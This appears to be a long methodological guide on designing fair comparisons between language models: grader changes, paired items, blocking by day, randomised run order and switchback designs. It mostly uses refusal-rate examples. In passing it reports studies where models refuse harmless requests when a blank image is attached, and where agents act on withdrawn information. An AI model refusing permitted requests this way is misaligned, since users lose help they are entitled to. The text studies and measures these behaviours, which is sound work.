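A provider may retire the model that an evaluator uses as a grader, or the evaluator may switch to a better one. To see how much the choice of grader matters, Messing had three models grade 141 answers to hazardous requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using five versions of the grading prompt. Messing then divided the uncertainty in the average safety score among its sources.

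| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Some judges are stricter overall | 43.8% |
| Answers differ within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular answers | 16.7% |
| A prompt's wording affects judges differently | 12.4% |
| A prompt's wording affects all judges alike | under 0.5% |

The three sources that involve judges make up 73% of the variance. About 94% of the answers were clearly safe, and the disagreement was mostly about the other 6%.

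A grader's overall strictness doesn't bias a comparison if the same grader scores both arms. Disagreement between graders about particular answers is harder to deal with because two models rarely give the same kinds of answers. Suppose models A and B each receive 1,000 harmful requests. A refuses 680 outright and B refuses 650. A also gives 40 partial refusals and B gives 100, in which they decline but still reveal some of the information. The old grader counts partial refusals as refusals and the new one does not, so B has more refusals under the old grader (750 to 720) and A has more under the new one (680 to 650).

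| Grading | A's refusal rate | B's refusal rate | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old grader for both | 72% | 75% | +3 points |
| New grader for both | 68% | 65% | −3 points |
| Old grader for A, new for B | 72% | 65% | −7 points |
| New grader for A, old for B | 68% | 75% | +7 points |

Using the same grader for both arms removes the 7-point differences, which come mostly from replacing the grader. The evaluator still has to decide whether a partial refusal counts, because that decision determines which model is ahead.

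The grading prompt has to stay the same too. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) kept one judge model and tried 12 grading prompts. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Messing's figure of under 0.5% for wording looks low by comparison partly because it covers only effects common to all the judges. The effect of a new wording on one judge falls mainly under the 12.4% in the table. AILuminate's mostly clear-cut answers also left less room for disagreement.

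Judges agree more on some tasks than on others. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the choice of judge explained 44% of the variance in scores for summaries but only 0.6% for translations. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences and found an average deviation of 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7. They consider most of these judges reliable in practice, so replacing one may make little difference on simple ratings like these.

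### Regrading and rerunning

A change of grader is easy to correct if the evaluator has stored the answers. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of AI safeguards, first used GPT-5-nano to judge whether attacks had succeeded, then switched to GPT-5-mini and regraded every stored response with it, without querying the tested models again. Measured success rates fell because the new judge was stricter, but the direction of the main comparison stayed the same for every pair of model and attack.

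Regrading works because grading happens only after the model has finished its answer, but the machine an agent runs on affects the work while it is under way. If a container runs out of memory at step 12, a new grader has no later steps to grade, so the evaluator has to rerun the task.

Terminal-Bench's version numbers now reflect this distinction. A change in the first number, as from 3.0 to 4.0, means that tasks, tools or resources have changed and evaluators must rerun their agents. A change in the second number means that only the grading has changed, so regrading the old runs is enough. After a change in the third number, old results remain valid.

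Rerunning is not always possible. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models after changing its tasks and harness, partly because some models were no longer publicly available. A new grader can still score a retired model's answers if they were stored.

The evaluator also has to store everything the grader needs, such as the files an agent produced. For tests on live websites, *WebFovea* (2026) recommends keeping a dated screenshot as evidence for each reference answer. In 13 of its 100 test tasks, the reference answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition. If the agents in a test like EverydayBench had worked on different days, regrading both arms on the same day would not be enough, because the older answers would have had more time to go out of date. The grader would need copies of the web pages as they were when each answer was given.

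A judge model on a commercial endpoint can change between sessions, so regrading both arms together is safer than adding new grades to old ones. Repeatedly grading a fixed set of reference answers can reveal such a change.

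## Pairing and blocking

Many comparisons need both pairing and blocking. Pairing means comparing the arms item by item, which removes differences between items. Blocking means collecting samples from every arm under conditions as alike as possible, such as the same hour on the same machine, and comparing the arms within each of these sets. This removes differences between periods.

### Comparing answers item by item

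Some harmful requests draw a refusal from almost every model, and others from almost none. If two models receive different requests, one of them may happen to get the set that is easier to refuse. If they receive the same requests, this luck affects both scores and largely drops out of the difference. The variance of the difference on one item is:

```
Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)
```

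The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the two models tend to refuse the same requests. For n independent items, the standard error of the average difference is √(Var(A − B)/n). An unpaired analysis leaves out the covariance, so it overestimates this standard error when the covariance is positive.

Suppose models A and B each receive the same 1,000 harmful requests, with these results:

| | B refuses | B answers | Total |
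|---|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 650 | 50 | 700 |
| A answers | 70 | 230 | 300 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

```
Var(A)     = 0.70 × 0.30                   = 0.2100
Var(B)     = 0.72 × 0.28                   = 0.2016
Cov(A, B)  = 0.65 − 0.70 × 0.72            = 0.1460
Var(A − B) = 0.2100 + 0.2016 − 2 × 0.1460  = 0.1196
```

Pairing reduces the standard error from √(0.4116/1,000), or 2.0 points, to √(0.1196/1,000), or 1.1 points. Without pairing, the evaluator would need about 3,400 requests per model to get the same precision.

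Paired comparison is an old statistical method, and course notes from the University of Edinburgh teach it for machine-learning models in general. Miller brought it to language-model evaluation in 2024, as one of five recommendations:

- Report a standard error with every score.
- Use clustered standard errors when questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage.
- Reduce noise by sampling several answers per question, or by using the probabilities of the next token where the format allows it.
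- When comparing two models, analyse the differences question by question.
- Calculate in advance how many questions the evaluation needs to detect the difference of interest.

Miller's example of how much pairing reduces variance contains an arithmetic mistake. In the example, two models' scores each have a variance of 1/12, and their correlation is 0.5. Miller concludes that pairing reduces the variance of the difference from 1/6 to 1/9. But the covariance is 1/24, so the paired variance is 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12, half the unpaired variance. Miller also uses 1/9 to calculate that an evaluation needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. With the correct variance, it needs 727.

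Measurements on real benchmarks agree with the corrected figure. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to the variance of a single model's score, or about half the variance of the unpaired difference. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the scores of two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points to be significant without pairing and by 8 points with it. Pairing doesn't remove the randomness in each model's answers, but if evaluators also average several answers per problem, a gap of 2 to 4 points is enough.

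### How widely evaluators use pairing

The available figures on adoption cover statistical tests in general. *Measuring what matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences, found that only 16% used statistical tests in their comparisons. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports that two commercial tools, promptfoo and Weights & Biases Weave, offered no estimate of uncertainty.

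Researchers who write about evaluation methods have adopted pairing more readily. *evalci* (2026) presents a software package for question-by-question comparison and argues that evaluators had the statistical methods but lacked a standard implementation. Arawjo's package, evalstats, also favours comparisons within items. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's method to more than two models. Outside AI research, *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends pairing on the same cases. NIST has applied a related method, a statistical model that estimates each item's difficulty, to 22 commercial models.

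Official guidance does not always go that far; the NAAIMES guide, for example, leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. Leaderboards also face a practical obstacle. Wang points out that a paired standard error describes the difference between two models, so a table with one error bar per model cannot show it.

None of Miller's five recommendations concerns when the runs take place. An evaluator could follow all of them and still test A in March and B in June.

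### Putting both arms in the same period

In the earlier example, every refusal rate rose by 3 points between the runs, so B appeared to lead by 2 points when it trailed by 1. If A ran on Monday and B ran on Tuesday, after a new filter had caused the rise, matching the items does not remove the rise from the comparison, because all of B's answers come from Tuesday and all of A's from Monday.

Pairing can make the mistake harder to notice. With the numbers from the table above, the paired 95% interval runs from −0.1 to +4.1 points and excludes the true difference of −1, which the wider unpaired interval included. Over many repetitions of the comparison, the paired interval would contain the true difference only 22% of the time, compared with 68% for the unpaired one.

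To block on days, the evaluator sends 500 of the requests to both models on Monday and the other 500 to both on Tuesday. The expected refusal rates are 70% for A and 69% for B on Monday, and 73% for A and 72% for B on Tuesday, so B's is 1 point lower each day.

| Items | Days | Expected B − A | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different for each arm | A on Monday, B on Tuesday | +2 points | about 2.0 |
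| Same for both arms | A on Monday, B on Tuesday | +2 points | about 1.1 |
| Different for each arm | Both arms on both days | −1 point | about 2.0 |
| Same for both arms | Both arms on both days | −1 point | about 1.1 |

Evaluators can block on servers and machines in the same way. During Anthropic's routing bug in 2025, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests depended on the cloud platform, so an evaluator comparing two prompts would have needed to run both on the same platform. For coding agents, a block could be one test machine on which every arm attempts the same tasks. Blocking by day also gives both arms the same date in the system prompt, a hidden variable that *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) examines.

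Blocking removes only the effects that the arms share. If Tuesday's filter applies only to B, the comparison within Tuesday still includes the filter's effect. The evaluator would at least see that the difference between the models changed from Monday to Tuesday, which they could not see if each arm ran on a different day.

### Arms paired by task but run a day apart

Chen's October 2026 study of translated documents is a hard case because its pairing was thorough. Each arm covered the same 1,080 combinations of task, simulated user, user language and repetition, and Chen compared the arms within these combinations. The agent's documents were a policy, a set of tool descriptions and a list of error messages. Chen counted a conversation as stalled if the agent gave at least five consecutive replies of no more than two tokens each, without using a tool.

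| Documents in Chinese | Run period | Stalled conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Earlier | 106 | 9.81% |
| All three | Earlier | 19 | 1.76% |
| Tool descriptions only | Later | 7 | 0.65% |
| Policy only | Later | 28 | 2.59% |
| Error messages only | Later | 49 | 4.54% |

Translating only the tool descriptions appeared to work 1.11 points better than translating everything (95% interval 0.36 to 1.86), a difference of 12 conversations. A change at the provider between the two run periods could account for all of this difference if it altered the stall rate by about 1 point. Only a much larger change could explain the gaps of 5 to 9 points between the English baseline and the three later arms.

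According to Chen's power analysis, the study had an 85% chance of detecting a difference of 4 points and a 17% chance of detecting one of 1.11 points. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the interval, which is narrow enough to imply a standard error of about 0.37 points and so power above 80%. Power of 17% fits a standard error of 1 point or more, about the size found in the comparisons with the English baseline, so Chen may have based the power analysis on those. If so, sampling noise is a smaller problem for this contrast than the 17% figure implies, and the main problem is the gap between the run periods.

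The comparisons among the three later arms do not cross that gap. Translating the tool descriptions led to 1.94 points fewer stalls than translating the policy, and 3.89 points fewer than translating the error messages. Chen had not registered any hypothesis about these differences, and the test environment was rebuilt partway through the later batch, with a break of under an hour. Even so, drift is a smaller threat to these comparisons than to the 1.11-point contrast.

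Chen says that a replication in a single period, with the order of the arms reversed, would settle the matter, but did not run one. The three new arms took 3,240 conversations, and reusing the two older arms saved another 2,160, so a fully blocked study would have needed two-thirds more conversations.

### Sixteen blocks and sixteen coin tosses

Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, built blocks into the design from the start. The study asked whether two language models turn a written theory into more similar programs when the theory comes as labelled instructions instead of connected prose. The design had four parts:

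1. Panossian set up 16 blocks, each with two slots.
2. In each block, one fair coin toss decided which slot got the labelled instructions. The other slot got the prose.
3. Each slot collected ten calls, because two models each translated five theories. The total was 16 × 2 × 10 = 320 calls.
4. Panossian calculated one difference between the formats for each block and averaged the 16 differences.

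The coin tosses came from a public random number that NIST published after Panossian had sealed the plan, so nobody could choose a convenient assignment. The hypothesis failed because the results met only 19 of the 108 registered criteria.

These blocks differed mainly in which of two wordings of the theories each model received, and all 320 requests went out within 492 seconds. An evaluator worried about drift could use the same layout with a day as the block and two sessions that day as the slots.

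The study has 16 independent units because Panossian tossed the coin 16 times. All ten calls in a slot got their format from the same toss, so anything else specific to that slot affected all ten and could look like an effect of the format. Making more calls per slot would make the estimate of each block's difference more precise, but it wouldn't add independent units.

The significance test assumes that the format made no difference to any answer, so swapping the labels in a block would only reverse the sign of that block's difference. The sixteen coin tosses that assigned the labels could have come out in 2^16 = 65,536 ways. The p-value is the share of these outcomes in which the average difference is at least as large as the observed one.

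Treating the calls as independent can greatly overstate the precision. Suppose an evaluation with the same layout gives every call a score, and scores from the same slot have a correlation of r, leaving aside whatever the two slots of a block share. The variance of the comparison is then larger than the naive calculation suggests by this factor:

```
inflation = 1 + (calls per slot − 1) × r
```

With r = 0.3, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The true standard error is therefore √3.7 ≈ 1.9 times the naive one, and the 160 calls in each arm carry as much information as about 43 independent calls.

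| Correlation within a slot | Inflation of variance | Independent calls that 160 are worth | False alarms in a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 160 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 84 | 16% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 43 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 29 | 40% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 16 | 54% |

Correlations can be near 1 when the calls repeat the same task. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested whether AI agents act on withdrawn information, with ten trials for each combination of scenario and model. In most combinations, either all ten trials were unsafe or none were. The study therefore compares systems by counting the combinations in which one system did worse than the other.

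Calls that share only a day will be much less correlated, but a session may contain many more of them. Suppose a coin toss assigns each session of 1,000 requests to A or B, the refusal rate is about 70%, and conditions shift each session's score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. Two answers from the same session then have a correlation of only 0.0009/0.2109, or about 0.0043. The inflation factor is still 1 + 999 × 0.0043, or about 5.3, so the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 190 independent ones. If both arms run in every session, the shared shift cancels out of the comparison.

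### What blocking costs

Even when conditions barely change, blocking requires no extra requests if the evaluator is already collecting both arms, but it reduces the degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information available for estimating the noise. With fewer degrees of freedom, an interval has to be wider to reach 95% coverage.

Suppose an evaluator runs two sessions on each of K days, one per arm. A blocked analysis uses the K daily differences and has K − 1 degrees of freedom. If the evaluator had assigned the 2K sessions to the arms at random, without regard to the day, the analysis would have 2K − 2. The table shows how much wider the blocked interval is because of its fewer degrees of freedom if the days don't differ, and how large the differences between days must be for blocking to offset this. The figures are for sessions of 1,000 new items each and a score of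 about 70%.

| Days | Degrees of freedom, blocked and unblocked | Extra width if days do not differ | Variation between days at which blocking breaks even (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 195% | 4.0 points |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 30% | 1.2 points |
| 8 | 7 and 14 | 10% | 0.7 points |
| 16 | 15 and 30 | 4% | 0.4 points |

The objection therefore matters with two or three blocks but very little with sixteen. Having few blocks also limits the coin-toss test. With four blocks, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/16, so even a perfectly consistent result cannot reach the 5% level. Five blocks lower the minimum to 1/32.

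Blocking becomes worthwhile sooner when both arms use the same items. In the refusal example, the two models' answers had a correlation of 0.71. If each day's two sessions use the same items, this correlation outweighs the loss with four blocks, even if there is no drift.

If the order of individual requests is randomized, the item can be the unit of analysis, and blocking by day then uses up very few of the available degrees of freedom. With 1,000 paired differences collected over five days, estimating a separate average for each day leaves 995 degrees of freedom instead of 999, a loss that makes no practical difference to the confidence interval.

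The comparison in the table is also generous to the unblocked design, because it assumes that sessions are randomly assigned to the arms. Running all of A before all of B lacks this protection against drift. Evaluators seldom know in advance that drift will be small, and *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) argues that the stability of performance needs to be checked.

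Smaller blocks are usually the best answer to the objection. An evaluator with 1,000 items can divide them into ten sets of 100 and run both arms on one set at a time. This gives ten block differences for the same number of requests. If conditions are stable, the interval is only about 8% wider than in an unblocked design. If the conclusion is about a service over several weeks, the evaluator should spread the ten blocks over those weeks.

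## Randomised and interleaved run order

Even within a block, the arms usually take turns, so their order can affect the comparison. If model A always runs in the first half of each hour and model B in the second, any change in the middle of the hour affects them differently. An order that cancels one kind of change may still leave the comparison badly biased by another.

### Three ways to fill four slots

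Suppose an evaluator has four sessions of equal length, or slots, and gives two to each arm. Conditions drift steadily, so scores in each slot are d points higher than in the one before. The drift then adds 0, d, 2d and 3d to the four slots. The bias in B − A is the average addition to B's slots minus the average addition to A's:

```
AABB:  (2d + 3d)/2 − (0 + d)/2   = 2d
ABAB:  (d + 3d)/2  − (0 + 2d)/2  = d
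ABBA:  (d + 2d)/2  − (0 + 3d)/2  = 0
```

Alternating the arms only halves the bias, because B always comes one slot after A. ABBA removes it by giving A the first and last slots and B the two in the middle, so both arms have the same average position.

ABBA works this well only if the drift is linear. If scores jump by s after the first slot and stay there, both of B's slots get the extra s but only one of A's does, so the bias is s/2. In the refusal example, where B trails A by 1 point, a 3-point jump would make B appear to lead by half a point.

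Strict alternation can fail instead when conditions change in step with it. If a scheduled job on the server changes scores by c in every second slot, ABAB puts all of B's runs and none of A's in the affected slots, so the bias is the full c. ABBA cancels this cycle, but it fails if conditions change only in the two middle slots, for example at a midday peak.

| Change in conditions | Addition to slots 1 to 4 | AABB | ABAB | ABBA |
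|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift | 0, d, 2d, 3d | 2d | d | 0 |
| Jump after slot 1 | 0, s, s, s | s/2 | s/2 | s/2 |
| Jump after slot 2 | 0, 0, s, s | s | 0 | 0 |
| Cycle that matches the alternation | 0, c, 0, c | 0 | c | 0 |
| Peak in the middle | 0, h, h, 0 | 0 | 0 | h |

*Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) examines a security-related timing measurement that compares pairs of requests sent one after the other to a shared AI server. The standard deviation between runs was 0.07 with two background clients sending very short requests, but 0.71 with a single client sending somewhat longer ones. Abu Bakar suspects that the single client cycled between busy and idle at about the pace of the measurement, so the two requests in a pair often met different conditions. Nobody recorded the server's internal schedule, so this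 explanation is unconfirmed.

The length of the slots often matters more than their pattern. Suppose refusal rates rise steadily by 3 points while an evaluator sends 1,000 requests to each of two models, A and B. Sending all of A's requests first biases the comparison by 1.5 points, while alternating single requests reduces the bias to 0.0015 points. The pattern matters mainly when slots have to be long, for instance because a server can hold only one model at a time and takes several minutes to load the other.

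### What a coin toss guarantees

An evaluator who doesn't know how conditions will change can randomise the order. One method is to divide the slots into consecutive pairs and toss a coin for each pair to decide which arm goes first. With four slots, the orders ABAB, ABBA, BAAB and BABA are then equally likely. Under steady drift, these orders have biases of d, 0, 0 and −d, which average to zero.

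The average bias is zero for any other pattern of change too, provided the change doesn't depend on the coin tosses. Every order is as likely as the same order with A and B swapped, which has the opposite bias.

This guarantee covers the procedure, not any single evaluation. If scores jump by s after the first slot, the estimated difference is off by s/2 under all four orders, two in favour of A and two in favour of B. Randomising avoids a systematic error in favour of B, but in this case the evaluation's result is no more accurate than with ABBA.

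More pairs make a large error less likely. A single jump of size s can affect only the pair in which it falls, so with K pairs the bias is at most s/K. For a 3-point jump, the limit is 1.5 points with two pairs, 0.3 points with ten and 0.003 points with 1,000.

Shuffling all the slots without pairing them also gives zero bias on average, but it allows more lopsided orders. With four slots, one shuffle in three produces AABB or BBAA. With 20 slots and a 3-point jump halfway through, the bias from a full shuffle has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, while coin tosses within pairs would give no bias. With 2,000 individual requests, the standard deviation for a full shuffle drops to 0.07 points, far below the sampling noise. A full shuffle is therefore good enough for most question sets, but not for a handful of long sessions.

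The harness also has to run requests in the assigned order. If it sends many requests in parallel or puts failed ones at the end of the queue, an arm with more errors will run later than planned. The evaluator can check the actual order by saving the start time of every attempt.

### A test based on the orders that could have occurred

A random order also allows a test like Panossian's, which compares the real result with the results under every other assignment the procedure could have produced. The test requires no assumption about the shape of the drift.

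*What is a randomization test?* (2022) distinguishes this procedure, a randomisation test, from a permutation test. A randomisation test is valid because researchers assigned the treatments at random, while a permutation test assumes that the labels would be interchangeable if there were no effect. Chauvin and colleagues' shuffling of log probabilities was a permutation test, since nobody can randomly assign replies to dates. The two tests sometimes use the same arithmetic, and researchers often confuse them.

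Whether the run order was actually randomised matters when some orders were impossible. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) describes a study that considers only a fixed list of reassignments. The p-value is valid if the experimenters drew the real assignment from that list. Reshuffling data with a similar list does not generally give a valid p-value if the data were not assigned by such a draw.

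Suppose an evaluator runs two sessions a day for six days, one for each model. Both models' refusal rates rise by 2 points a day, and B refuses 1 point more than A every day. The one-sided p-value depends on how the evaluator assigned the sessions:

| How the evaluator assigned the sessions | Possible assignments | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One coin toss for each day | 64 | 0.016 |
| One coin toss for all six days together | 2 | 0.50 |
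| Six of the 12 sessions drawn at random for A | 924 | 0.35 |
| A always first, by choice | 1 | no randomisation test possible |

The scores are identical in all four rows. With one coin toss for the whole period, the second session might have had higher refusal rates every day, and the data can't rule this out. Counting 64 assignments in that case would make the p-value too small. Drawing six of the 12 sessions at random has the opposite problem, because many draws give B most of the later days, when refusal rates were higher, so a difference of 1 point is unremarkable.

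Methods sections should therefore describe the procedure that produced the order. "We randomised the runs" could refer to any of the first three rows.

### How often order affects computer benchmarks

The largest study of run order comes from research on computer performance. *Avoiding the Ordering Trap in Systems Performance Measurement* (Duplyakin, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 56 papers from three leading conferences, all with complete published code and performance measurements on real machines. Only four papers stated the order of the experiments. In the code for all 56, about two-thirds of the experiments ran in a fixed order and 30% had no defined order. The researchers found no code that randomised the order.

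They then built a test for order dependence:

1. Choose a fixed order for the benchmarks, such as the order in which a script would normally run them.
2. Restore the machine to a clean state. In this study, that meant reinstalling the operating system and rebooting.
3. Run all the benchmarks, using the fixed order in half of the runs and a new random order in the other half. Mix the two kinds of run over the whole collection period.
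4. For each benchmark, test whether the results under the fixed and random orders could come from the same distribution, with a correction for the number of tests.
5. Compare the 95% confidence intervals of the two medians. If they don't overlap, the order could change a conclusion.

Over nine months, Duplyakin and colleagues collected almost 2.3 million measurements on more than 1,700 servers. The measurements covered 1,880 configurations, each a benchmark with particular settings on one type of server.

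| Type of benchmark | Configurations | Results differed significantly by order | Intervals did not overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1,198 | 87% | 81% |
| Processor | 682 | 70% | 56% |
| All | 1,880 | 81% | 72% |

The average difference between the fixed and random orders was about 8% for memory and 7% for processors, and some configurations differed by 50% or more. The 72% figure does not mean that 72% of published conclusions are wrong. With so many measurements, the intervals are narrow enough to detect even small differences, and many of the configurations are closely related and probably respond to order in the same way.

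The cause also differs from that of most drift in AI evaluations. Each machine had only one user at a time and started from a clean state, so the order mattered mainly because of carry-over, where one benchmark leaves something behind that affects the next, such as cached data, a changed memory layout or a hot processor. The closest parallel for AI evaluators is a series of agent tasks on the same test machine, where files or background processes from one task can affect the next. Separate questions sent to a commercial endpoint should be less exposed to carry-over.

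### Two AI studies that tried both designs

Repeating a study in interleaved order shows whether the original schedule could have produced its result. Abu Bakar did this after measuring the timing signal at eight levels of server load. The runs had taken place in one block per level, over about two and a half hours. Real users were also on the server, so changes in their traffic might have looked like an effect of the load level. Abu Bakar then repeated three of the levels in 15 rounds, each covering all three. The numbers express how clearly the signal stood out from the noise:

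| Added load | In separate blocks | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Full | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The qualitative conclusions did not change. The signal was still strongest without added load and weakest at 40%, but its size at full load fell by about half. The original schedule may have inflated the first full-load measurement, or the server may have been in a different state during the second experiment.

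However, the evidence for part of the ranking was weaker in the interleaved experiment. If we treat the runs as unpaired and use the published standard deviations, the gap between full and 40% load was about 3.6 standard errors in the blocked experiment but only 1.6 in the interleaved one. The interleaved data alone therefore give little reason to believe that the signal recovers at full load. A round-by-round analysis might be more precise.

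Abu Bakar also points out that every round used the same order, starting with no added load, then 40%, then full. Steady drift is unlikely to be a problem, because the fastest trend in the data was only about 0.002 per slot. But full load always followed 40% load, so any lingering effect of the 40% condition could have affected the full-load result. Randomising the order within each round would have dealt with this.

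The other study, *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), tested whether attaching a blank image makes AI models refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects. In the main experiment, the image raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate from 12% to 63%. The researchers sent the requests with and without the image concurrently, as two arms of one job. In each of 127 such pairs, the arms started within the same second, and the median overlap between their collection periods was 77%.

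Arms that start together may still run under different conditions. In at least one pair, the arms overlapped by only 10%, so one ran mostly after the other had finished. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the central comparison on three models. For each of 100 prompts, they created one request with the image and one without, then sent all 200 requests in a shuffled order.

| Model | Increase in refusals, concurrent arms | Increase in refusals, shuffled requests |
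|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22 points | 18 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23 points | 23 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 points | 42 points |

The refusal result held for all three models. Gemini's result matched exactly because the model returned the same 200 replies as before, character for character, so, as Zhang and colleagues note, it gives no evidence about whether scheduling matters when answers vary. The other two models provide more evidence, but with 100 prompts, each estimate has a standard error of roughly 4 or 5 points. The control can rule out scheduling as the source of a 40-point effect, but it would have missed a scheduling error of 2 or 3 points, which is enough to reverse many comparisons between models.

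### The order of items inside a conversation

So far, "order" has meant when each request reaches the server. An evaluator may also put many items into one conversation, so that the earlier items and the model's own answers are in its context when it answers the next one. This saves money when a language model grades thousands of answers, but it introduces an order effect that would occur even if the server never changed.

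*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) measured this effect with about 84,000 requests to twelve models. The models made yes-or-no judgments about code, forum comments and meals. Each item appeared both in a new conversation and after 5 to 50 earlier judgments, which were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed. In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the most common verdict differed from the one in a new conversation. Some of these differences would have happened by chance, because each verdict came from only ten random samples.

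We can be fairly confident that earlier judgments affect later ones, but not that they make a grader stricter. Temkit reports an average shift of about 5 percentage points toward "no", but this average comes from combining scores with opposite signs. By the paper's own formula, "yes" became more common after all three kinds of history, by about 11 points after mostly "no" answers, 10 after mixed ones and 5 after mostly "yes". A separate experiment on answer probabilities also found that "yes" became more likely after either kind of one-sided history.

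In an experiment with two models, Temkit placed five one-sided judgments at the beginning, at the end or throughout a 50-turn conversation, and their effect was about the same each time.

The evidence for mixing good and bad items is also weaker than the paper suggests. When three models judged 21 items in one conversation, sorted from clearly good to clearly bad, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%. The share would have risen anyway because the items got worse, but Temkit attributes the rise to the models' own earlier answers. When verdicts were compared with those from new conversations, the sorted order had no significant overall effect (p = 0.31), while the mixed order had a clear one.

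Temkit's main recommendation, a new conversation for every item, avoids the problem. This is especially important when comparing arms, because if a grader sees A's and B's answers alternately in one conversation, each grade for B can depend on what A wrote. With a new conversation for every answer, the evaluator can safely shuffle the grading order, which also protects against changes in the grader over time.

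### When one arm affects the other

Separate requests can also affect each other. Interleaving runs both arms on the same account, and often on the same server, at the same time, so they may compete for processing power or for a limited number of requests per minute. This competition can create a difference between the arms that wouldn't exist if each ran alone.

Even a perfectly randomised order would not prevent one agent from making another fail when they run at the same time. In the earlier example of time limits, agent A ran out of time if replies took 13% longer, while agent B had plenty of time to spare. If running them together makes every reply take 15% longer, A fails only because B is running too.

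Other traffic can greatly affect measurements that depend on timing. In one of Abu Bakar's experiments, two background clients reduced the strength of the timing signal from 0.78 to 0.21. Ordinary answers to questions without a time limit are much less sensitive to it.

The usual analysis assumes that there is no interference between slots. Panossian states this as the assumption that the result in each slot depends only on the format assigned to that slot. The assumption is reasonable in that study because the requests were independent and shared no conversation, but Panossian acknowledges that the data can't test it.

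An evaluator can reduce interference by lowering the number of simultaneous requests until response times match those of an arm running alone. Running the arms on separate accounts or servers also reduces interference, but any difference between the servers becomes a confound. Swapping the servers between blocks so that each arm spends equal time on each one solves this.

Like blocking, run order can't remove an effect that applies to only one arm. If B gets a new filter after the second of four slots, the ABBA order averages one B slot without the filter and one with it, so the evaluator should report the two periods separately.

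In live tests with real users, an arm can change the tasks it receives. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of two models that draft emails. Both succeed on 90% of routine requests, but the new model succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the old one on 30%. The new model also writes excellent drafts more often, so its users trust it with harder tasks the next time. Over two rounds, its average success rate is 81%, compared with 87% for the old model, although it is at least as good on every type of request. Comparing the models on the same set of requests would reveal this, but changing the run order of the live test would not.

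### Switchback experiments

A switchback experiment is designed for arms that would interfere with each other if run at the same time and whose effects can carry over when they run in sequence. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, define it as repeatedly turning an intervention on and off for a whole system. Only one arm is active at a time, so the arms don't compete for the server, but the effects of one time slot may continue into the next.

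*Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) traces the first formal discussion of carry-over in experiments randomised over time to the statistician William Cochran in 1939.

Carry-over could occur in an AI evaluation if harmful requests trigger stricter checks on the account. Suppose A's requests trigger checks that last for ten minutes after A stops and raise B's refusal rate by 6 points while they last, but B's requests have no such effect on A. With one-hour slots, B's average refusal rate rises by 1 point in each slot that follows A. Strict alternation starting with A biases the comparison by the full point because B always follows A. ABBA reduces the bias to half a point because only one of B's two slots follows A. Switching more often reduces bias from drift but increases bias from carry-over.

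The standard remedy is to discard the data from a burn-in period at the start of each slot, when the previous arm may still have an effect. The table shows how much data a ten-minute burn-in would remove from an eight-hour day, with one coin toss for each pair of slots.

| Slot length | Coin tosses in 8 hours | Carry-over in a B slot after A, without burn-in | Data left after burn-in |
|---|---|---|---|
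| 15 minutes | 16 | 4 points | 33% |
| 30 minutes | 8 | 2 points | 67% |
| 1 hour | 4 | 1 point | 83% |
| 2 hours | 2 | 0.5 points | 92% |

Half-hour slots look like a sensible compromise here. Two-hour slots preserve most of the data, but with only two coin tosses, a randomisation test cannot give a p-value below 0.25. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) also links a switchback's precision to its total number of assignments.

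Hu and Wager calculated how much burn-in can reduce error when the effect of the previous slot fades at a steady percentage rate. Without burn-in, the error of a standard switchback shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), where T is the length of the experiment, so halving the error requires an experiment eight times as long. With well-chosen burn-in periods, the error shrinks almost as fast as T^(−1/2), so halving it requires an experiment about four times as long.

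The evaluator also has to know how long the carry-over lasts. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* proposes measuring this with a series of specially designed switchbacks. A simpler pilot might work for the account checks. The evaluator would send A's harmful requests for a while, then send B's requests and record how long B's refusal rate takes to stop falling.

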